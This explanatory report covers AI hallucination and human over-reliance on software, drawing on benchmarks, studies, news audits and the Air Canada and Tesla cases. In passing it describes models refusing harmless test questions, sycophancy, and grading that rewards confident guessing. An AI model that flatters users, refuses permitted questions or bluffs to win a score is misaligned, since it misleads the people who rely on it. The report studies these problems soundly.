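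All four models were still overconfident. They abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the check they scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful remedy look harmful. It is weaker evidence that such scores are the main reason models still hallucinate, because the researchers didn't train one model under each kind of grading and compare them.

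### How often current models are wrong

Some newer tests do penalise errors. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026. It tests models' recall of facts from business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only if its probability of being right is above a threshold of 0.5.

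Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro led the original version with a score of 13, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. The improvement is probably larger than these scores suggest, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy. Leaked questions probably don't explain the improvement, since 86 models scored almost the same on the published questions as on the secret ones.

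A model with a high net score can still make too many errors for medical use. With a penalty of 9 per error, the same answers from Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29. The model might abstain more often if the question stated that penalty, but a hospital would have to test whether it does before relying on it.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. For Claude Fable 5.2 the rate is roughly 57% (12 out of 21), although only 12% of its answers are wrong overall. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest, at 8%, probably because small models store few facts and it declines most questions. The hallucination rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks an answer, so a buyer needs to see it beside accuracy.

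Tests of knowledge also miss lapses on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 groups of four closely related questions, 544 in all. At least three of four human testers solved the original question in every group. Each model answered every question six times, without search or other tools.

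The researchers used these answers to estimate two figures. The first, single-try accuracy, is the chance that one answer is correct. The second, stricter figure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on each of four tries, which requires 16 correct answers.

| Model | One answer correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
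| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on a single try but 29 points apart on the stricter measure. Part of the gap comes from refusals to answer harmless questions. Counting refusals and other missing answers as correct would have given Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 67.4%.

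The figures also show that errors cluster on particular questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of error on each try, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 70% of groups. It reaches 92.4% because it tends to fail the same few questions every time. A user who asks one of those questions again will probably get another wrong answer. Across all 18 models, repeated failures account for about half of the shortfall on the strict measure, and answers that vary between tries account for the other half.

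*Humanity's First Exam* is a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use, because it includes only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. On text-only questions, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the strict measure, a result more relevant to a program that drafts notes. The human testers averaged 90.8% on the original questions, below the best models' single-try accuracy, and nobody tested whether they would be right 16 times in a row.

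### Ways to reduce false statements, and where they fail

Retrieval helps most when a model lacks a fact that a reliable document contains. The medical software firm could search a drug reference and tell the model to base its warnings on the entries found. Several studies have found that retrieval reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive. Retrieval does little to stop a model from miscounting letters or misreading the patient's own record.

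A program that retrieves documents can cite them, so readers can check its answers. Software can easily confirm that a cited page exists, which would have exposed the invented court cases that some lawyers have submitted. Confirming that the page supports the statement is harder because it requires reading both. A page can also support a statement but be out of date. The BBC/EBU toolkit lists several kinds of citation faults, including invented links, sourcing claims that nobody can verify and stories credited to the wrong publisher.

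A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, which makes it possible to treat doubtful answers differently from reliable ones. To measure calibration, an analyst groups answers by stated confidence and checks what share of each group is correct. If a model gives 100 warnings with 90% confidence and only 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Later training can worsen calibration. In OpenAI's own tests on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

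A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated in one area. Among answers given with 90% confidence, it might be right 90% of the time overall, but 95% of the time for common drugs and 60% for rare ones. The firm would have to check calibration for each group separately, as it would when looking for discrimination.

Cautious wording is a less precise signal than a percentage. In the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. A second AI judge gave lower figures but ranked the companies in the same order. Nobody counted the hedges in correct answers, so it is unclear whether an Anthropic model's answer is more likely to be wrong when it hedges.

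Abstention reduces errors, but the model answers fewer questions. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) measures this trade-off using coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, and the error rate among those answers. In the SimpleQA experiment, the agreement check cut Gemini 3 Pro's coverage from about 99% to 70% and its error rate from 28% to 13%. Varying the cutoff for abstaining produces a curve of error rate against coverage, which lets researchers compare methods without choosing a single acceptable level of risk.

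A model can abstain on the wrong questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six small, downloadable models about concepts that don't exist. The models wrongly treated a concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and made up an explanation 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. A user who assumes that a term is real is therefore more likely to be misled than one who asks whether it is. The models differed widely, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Those that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of their apparent caution was a general reluctance to answer.

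The last common method is to have a second system check the first, which works well if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the hospital's model produces ten false drug warnings a month and a second model catches 90% of false warnings, so about one a month gets through. If both models learned the same error about five of those drug pairs, the second model will miss all five of those warnings and about half a warning from the other five, so about 5.5 a month get through.

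Models often fail the same questions, at least on the kind of questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. In one group of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused few errors. In groups where at least three models failed at least one question, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failed answers on average. Kelly and colleagues would expect 43% if each model's failures fell on a random question. Buying the second model from another company therefore gives less protection than buyers might expect.

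For drug warnings, the better checker is probably ordinary code that looks up each pair of medicines in a maintained database and blocks any warning it cannot confirm. The code doesn't share the model's factual errors, but it will fail if the database is incomplete or the note misspells a drug's name. It can check facts that someone has already listed, but not a sentence such as "the patient is recovering well".

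### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian case shows what can happen when nobody makes such a check. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for $1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel.

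The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy but contradicted it, so checking that the link worked would not have revealed the error. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on that page. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another or to check one against the other.

Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website,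 whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. He awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The record doesn't establish that the chatbot's false answer was an AI hallucination, although the case is often cited as an example of one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the false answer may well have been a sentence that an employee wrote and nobody updated. This made no difference to liability, because the tribunal asked whether the company had taken reasonable care to make sure the statement was accurate. A company that uses a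 language model can expect the same question.

### Audits of news answers

Errors about the news are harder to assess than errors about a fare, because an answer can contain only true statements and still mislead. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They found major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20% of the answers (EBU, 2025). Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, more than double the share for any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing. The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study.

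In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, audited six chatbots and four search engines. They asked 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. The chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse, according to *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026).

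Two days before NPR's report, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published less encouraging results. It asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, including claims about wars and royal quarrels. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published its own articles about it. Failed retrieval may have caused the later errors, since a correction was available by then. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes how chatbots can also get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend conspiracy theories some legitimacy.

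These results don't show whether the 20% figure from 2025 has fallen, because the audits used different questions and standards. State propaganda may be an easier test than ordinary news, since fact-checkers have often debunked it at length before anyone asks a chatbot about it. Thirty questions are also too few to distinguish similar products, because a single answer changes a chatbot's score by more than 3 percentage points.

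### One false belief and the wider supply of information

Air Canada's chatbot misled one customer, and the tribunal could identify the false statement, the person who believed it and the exact loss. A phone call to the airline could have corrected the belief before the flights. The wider supply of information is damaged when falsehoods become common in the places where people and software look for facts, or when people can no longer agree on which sources to trust. This damage has no single victim and can continue after every individual mistake has been corrected.

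An error rate doesn't show whether people are getting different false answers or the same one. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about the news and 1% get a false answer. If the 10,000 false answers are all different, most will probably never be repeated. If all 10,000 people get the same false story, they can confirm it to one another, and some will publish it. Those pages can then appear in search results and future training data, and a model that retrieves one will have a real source for a false claim. Different models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes this second outcome more likely.

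The number of people exposed matters too. The EBU cites a 2025 Reuters Institute survey in which 7% of online news readers, and 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants to get news. A summary at the top of a search page can also reach people who never chose to use a chatbot, so its poor performance in the NPR test may matter more than the chatbots' good performance.

To measure this kind of damage, researchers would have to track how many people see each false claim a chatbot produces, which websites repeat it, and whether a correction reaches the same readers. The audits sample answers, so they measure only whether chatbots produce false claims. They also don't show whether AI makes the information people get worse than it would otherwise be. A person who switches from a search engine to a chatbot that challenges propaganda may end up better informed, even if the chatbot sometimes invents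 a detail.

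## How people come to over-rely on software, and how that is measured and reduced

A false answer does little damage if the reader notices the mistake, but a reader who over-relies on the software accepts it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe over-reliance as usually unintentional. For example, the doctor who signed a discharge note without opening it never decided to let the program judge whether the patient was fit to go home.

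### Reliance and trust

Reliance is an action, whereas trust is an attitude. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A doctor who is behind schedule may sign notes written by the hospital's software despite distrusting it.

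People's own accounts of how much they rely on software are only a rough guide to their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who said they relied more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often. But the correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. A hospital that surveyed its doctors about the program would learn little about how many false warnings they catch.

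The opposite mistake is under-reliance, or rejecting correct outputs. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, people may under-rely on software because they overestimate their own abilities, dislike automation, or have seen the software make a mistake. Under-reliance can be just as serious as over-reliance. A doctor who has seen several false drug warnings may dismiss a true one and send the patient home on a dangerous combination of medicines.

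### Why people accept wrong outputs

Ibrahim and colleagues draw on research that explains a person's reliance on software by three judgements: how likely the software is to be right, how likely the person is to be right without it, and how much is at stake. They trace errors in these judgements to the model, the system around it and the user.

A language model's writing style can make it seem more reliable than it is. It produces true and false statements equally fluently, and readers tend to take an unhedged statement as a confident one. Citations and a neat structure add to the impression of expertise. Training can make this worse, because the people who rate a model's answers often prefer confident ones whether or not they are correct. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, also makes errors harder to notice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people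 examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A doctor who already suspects that two drugs are dangerous together is therefore less likely to notice that a warning about them is false.

The interface determines how much effort a check takes. In the hospital's program, signing a note takes one click, but comparing it with the ward chart means opening another system. If the screen doesn't show how certain the model is, the doctor also can't tell which notes most need checking. Typing indicators and text that appears word by word create a further problem in chatbots by making them seem more like people.

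Users contribute to over-reliance through automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. People who don't enjoy demanding thinking (a low "need for cognition" in psychology) are more likely to over-rely. People also misjudge what a model can do from what they have seen it do. A user who sees a model solve a hard problem may assume it can count the steaming mugs in a photograph, although models still fail some such questions.

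Even careful users can lack the time to check what software produces. Suppose a doctor takes three minutes to check a software-written note, and one note in 100 contains a serious error. The doctor then spends an average of five hours checking for each error found. If the software improves until only one note in 1,000 contains a serious error, the average rises to 50 hours, and nearly all of that work will seem pointless to the doctor. Ibrahim and colleagues expect over-reliance to remain a problem as AI improves, partly because the remaining errors will be more convincing.

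The organisation decides how much time staff have to check the software's output. If a hospital plans its discharges assuming that each note takes 30 seconds, its doctors can't spend three minutes on one. Managers who present the software as authoritative also imply that checking is unnecessary. When several hospitals use the same program this way, the same error can go unnoticed in all of them.

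### Emotional dependence

Some classifications, including the MIT AI Risk Repository, group emotional dependence on a chatbot with over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues connect the two but describe different processes. Over-reliance is a failure of judgement in a particular case, while dependence develops as a person repeatedly turns to software for company, comfort or decisions.

People can become dependent on software even when its outputs are correct. A lonely person may talk to a chatbot every evening and receive kind, accurate replies, yet gradually stop calling friends. Making the model more accurate would not prevent this, and counting how often users accept errors would not detect it. Researchers would have to track the person's wellbeing and relationships over time. Dependence and the acceptance of errors can also reinforce each other, since someone attached to a chatbot may be less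 willing to question its advice.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person's final answer agrees with the software's. It is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because the person may have reached the same answer independently. Researchers therefore often ask for an answer before showing the advice. They can then count how often people switch, or for numerical answers calculate the "weight of advice":

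weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A doctor might expect a patient to recover in 4 days, see the software predict 8, and settle on 5. The weight is then (5 − 4) / (8 − 4), or 0.25. It measures how much the software changed her estimate, but not whether she was right to change it.

To judge that, an analyst has to count right and wrong outputs separately. Suppose the hospital's program recommends for or against a clinic visit for 100 patients and is wrong about 20 of them. Because there are only two options, a doctor who rejects a wrong recommendation makes the right decision, while rejecting a right one is an error. The hospital then warns its doctors that the program makes mistakes.

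| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 8 | 14 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 8 | 20 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 | 60 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 74 |

The warning halves over-reliance, but accuracy falls from 80% to 74% because the doctors reject 12 more correct recommendations while catching only six more errors. A hospital that measured only over-reliance would miss the fall in accuracy and judge the warning a success.

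The warning could still be worthwhile if the two kinds of mistake aren't equally harmful. If each accepted error does k times as much harm as each rejected correct recommendation, the total harm is 12k + 8 before the warning and 6k + 20 after it, so the warning reduces harm only if k is greater than 2. Accepting a wrong "no visit" for a patient with an infection might well be more than twice as harmful as sending a healthy patient to the clinic. The hospital has to judge the value of k itself, because the table doesn't include it.

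Even before the warning, the doctors were right 80% of the time, the same as if they had accepted every recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the software together perform better than either does alone, so these doctors' reliance would not qualify.

Schemmer and colleagues also propose two separate scores, which count only cases where the person's first answer and the advice differ:

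- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the correct advice, out of all cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps the correct answer, out of all cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Suppose a doctor assesses 100 patients before and after seeing the program's advice. In 20 cases she is wrong at first and the program is right. She switches in six of them and under-relies in the other 14, so her relative AI reliance is 6/20, or 30%. In ten other cases she is right and the program is wrong. She keeps her answer in seven of them and over-relies in the other three, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. A hospital that saw these scores would have little reason to warn her against trusting the program too much.

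These scores require people to answer before they see the advice, and answering first may make them less likely to accept wrong advice. The scores may therefore underestimate over-reliance in ordinary work, where the recommendation is often on the screen from the start. Researchers also don't yet agree on terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, shows that switching from a wrong answer to correct advice can be called either "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance". The review also finds little research on whether the measures are valid across fields.

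These schemes are harder to apply to language models. A user may keep one paragraph of an answer, rewrite another and ask more questions, so there is no single point at which they accept the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a model's text remains in the final version, tracking its influence from turn to turn, and planting errors to see who notices them.

For tasks with no clear right answer, one proposal is to define over-reliance as relying on the model and not getting the desired outcome. This definition could confuse judgement with luck, because a patient might follow sound advice and get worse, or follow terrible advice and recover.

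### Do explanations help?

Many researchers hoped that people would catch more errors if software explained its recommendations. In several early studies, explanations raised people's accuracy, but the software was so much more accurate than the people that they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In one task, detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51%, the software 87%, and the two together about 75%.

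In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) designed a fairer test by matching the software's accuracy to people's. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases behind the recommendation. To give participants a reason to do better than the AI, the researchers paid a bonus for each correct answer and a larger one for high overall accuracy.

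On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed only its confidence and 88% when it also explained itself. On the other two tasks, advice also helped, but explanations added no significant benefit. Explanations generally raised accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and logic questions, but not on the book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's mistakes unaided. Explanations written by a human expert did no better overall, so the poor quality of the software's explanations wasn't the only problem.

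The researchers also tried an adaptive design, which presented arguments for two possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed less with doubtful recommendations, but their accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because people can suspect a mistake without knowing the right answer.

Schemmer and colleagues found a more favourable result with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each participant answered, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

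| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept correct advice, though the increase was only just statistically significant, and self-reliance didn't change significantly. Average trust hardly changed either, at 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them on a seven-point scale, which is further evidence that reliance can change without a change in trust. People in this experiment mainly relied on the AI too little, so a measure that encouraged them to follow its advice had plenty of room to help. The AI was right 86% of the time on ordinary reviews, and people using it under those conditions would probably have gained more by accepting all its advice.

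Later results are also mixed. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led people to accept more correct advice than explanations that only listed important features. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's performance with and without explanations.

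*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) tested plain-language explanations of AI advice in an experiment. The explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when the AI gave separate advice for each kind of data it had used. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, and nothing in the results suggests they helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

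*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes that these failures occur because an explanation helps only if it lets a person check the answer. Highlighting the word "delicious" shows what influenced a model but doesn't prove that a review is positive. In the hospital, a sentence explaining how two drugs interact could be as false as the warning. A link to the relevant entry in a drug reference would let the doctor check the warning.

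### Slowing people down, expressing doubt and showing sources

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredients to replace to cut carbohydrates. One group had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only on request.

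Together, these designs reduced over-reliance significantly compared with only showing explanations. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a software company that followed customer feedback might remove the features that worked best. The designs also helped people with a high need for cognition, who are already inclined to think things through, more than they helped others.

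A less intrusive method is to have the model express uncertainty in its own answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with the system less and were right more often. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

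The difference suggests that developers should test the exact wording of hedges with users. They also need to make sure that a model hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong. If the hospital's program attached "I'm not sure" to every warning, the doctors could not tell which to check, and they might reject more true warnings.

Another approach is to show links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud while using a language model, then ran an experiment with 308 others. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

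Contradictions are hard to use in practice, since no company would add them deliberately. Providing sources is more practical, if they are real and relevant. Ibrahim and colleagues note that both experiments used simple factual questions. Someone who uses a model to plan a treatment or write a report has many more claims to check.

### Members of the public and medical chatbots

People also have to give a chatbot the right information and understand its reply. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read doctor-written descriptions of medical problems, and had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o,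 Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they normally would.

When the models were given the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the group without the assigned chatbots.

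Over-reliance can explain only part of this result. Participants often left out important symptoms, so the models had less information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, about twice as often as participants included one in their final answers. Many people therefore saw correct information and didn't use it, which is closer to under-reliance. A warning to trust the chatbot less could have made these results worse.

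The participants were reading about invented patients, so they may have taken less care than someone with real chest pain. Newer models have also replaced all three that the researchers tested, and a model that asked better questions might narrow the gap of at least 60 percentage points in naming conditions. The study is still strong evidence against judging a medical chatbot only by its own test scores, because that gap appeared only when people used the models.

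### Deskilling

The experiments on explanations, forcing functions, hedges and sources used short sessions. Bansal and colleagues' participants, for example, spent an average of 13 minutes on the reviews. Such tests can't show whether a doctor will still stop to think the thousandth time the same delay or hedge appears. None of these interventions appears to have been shown to keep working over months of ordinary use. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence of harm from over-reliance on language models is still limited, partly, they say, because there are few good ways to measure it.

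Long use of software can also cause deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Some of the best-known evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies, during which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021.

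The researchers compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

Deskilling is a plausible cause, but the study was observational. It compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use the software or not, so changes in workload or in the patients could have contributed. The study also doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether practice without the software would reverse it.

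The software was off during these examinations, so no doctor could have accepted a wrong output from it. Deskilling can therefore follow from months of sensible reliance. Deskilling matters for over-reliance because a doctor who is worse at finding adenomas is also less able to notice when the software misses one. Relative self-reliance doesn't measure this loss directly, because it counts only cases in which the person's first answer was right, and a deskilled doctor will have fewer of those.

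Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Few people mind that calculators have weakened their mental arithmetic, since calculators are almost always right and the skill is narrow. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models are different because they are less reliable and affect broader abilities, such as reasoning and judgement. Their concern is reasonable, but the colonoscopy study tests one narrow visual skill, so it provides little evidence either way. In colonoscopy, the practical harm depends on how often doctors will have to work without the software, and a hospital could prepare them by scheduling regular unaided practice.

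### Benavides v. Tesla

A fatal crash in Florida shows how over-reliance on software can cause physical harm even when a driver knows its limits. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a set of driver-assistance features that steer the car and control its speed. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

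According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alert or brake. The driver, McGee, had overridden Autopilot's 45 mph limit by pressing the accelerator. The parties disputed whether pressing it had also disabled the automatic brakes.

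McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job. The plaintiffs said he also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Whether or not he believed that, he took his eyes off the road despite knowing his responsibility.

Tesla's countermeasures had little lasting effect on the driver. In three months of owning the car, he received 23 "strikeouts", Autopilot's penalty for inattentive driving, many of them less than ten minutes apart. After a strikeout he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the final drive he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. One driver's record can't show how well such warnings work in general, but it does show how easily a person can make a habit of getting around a penalty meant to force attention.

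Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but let them activate it on two-lane county roads like this one. At trial, the plaintiffs argued that the car should also have had software to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Unlike a warning, the blocking software and automatic braking would not have depended on McGee changing his behaviour.

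It is less certain that Autopilot caused the crash. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without driver assistance. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, as the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog (2025) reports. Damages against Tesla totaled $243 million, with $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

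Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed in July with three other business groups, supports Tesla. It argues that the three safeguards were not standard in 2019, that manufacturers need not warn of obvious dangers, and that the verdict will discourage companies from adding safety features. It also points out that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for hazards that don't exist and be hit from behind. This trade-off is real and resembles the one in the hospital between missing errors and rejecting correct recommendations. It is a weaker objection to monitoring the driver or restricting where Autopilot works.

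The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court upholds liability, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

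## Incidents that involve more than one of the harms

Someone coding the crash in *Benavides v. Tesla* for an incident database could classify it as a software failure, because the car failed to brake, or as over-reliance, because the driver was inattentive. How common each harm appears to be therefore depends partly on coders' choices in such cases.

### One question about every incident

Ibrahim and colleagues avoided that choice by asking only whether an incident involved over-reliance. They gave the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database to three language models and counted an incident only if all three answered yes. They counted 147 incidents, or 11%.

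Their instructions defined over-reliance broadly, to include people who followed AI recommendations without checking them and organisations that let AI decide alone when the decision needed human judgement. They excluded cases where a system only made errors, and cases of bias unless people had failed to verify the biased output. They also excluded deepfake scams, because the software's output deceived victims who had not chosen to rely on it. The hospital's low scores for patients who speak a minority language would therefore count as over-reliance only if the description mentioned that doctors had followed the scores without checking them.

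One of the researchers coded 100 incidents by hand, without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. Two coders who answered at random, each saying yes as often as these did, would have agreed on about 53. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (0.78 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.53

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues call their result moderate and consider it good enough for describing trends.

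The disagreements suggest that 147 is too low. The researcher accepted 26 of the 37 incidents in the sample that the models had labelled as over-reliance, but found another 11 among the other 63. If the same rates held for the whole database, it would contain about 310 such incidents (147 × 26/37 + 1,192 × 11/63). This is a rough estimate, because it depends on one person's judgement and the paper describes half of the sample as over-reliance while its results table gives 37%.

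### One label for every incident

In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues published a study of 9,001 incidents from three public databases, recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 read the records and press articles about each incident and had to choose only one of the MIT AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains for it.

The study's codebook has rules for some ambiguous cases. Wrong information that misled someone belongs under false information (3.1), while a wrong action by a car or robot belongs under lack of robustness (7.3). But no rule covers a false statement that somebody believed without checking. The coder has only a general instruction to choose the category that the material focuses on, so the label depends largely on how journalists covered the incident.

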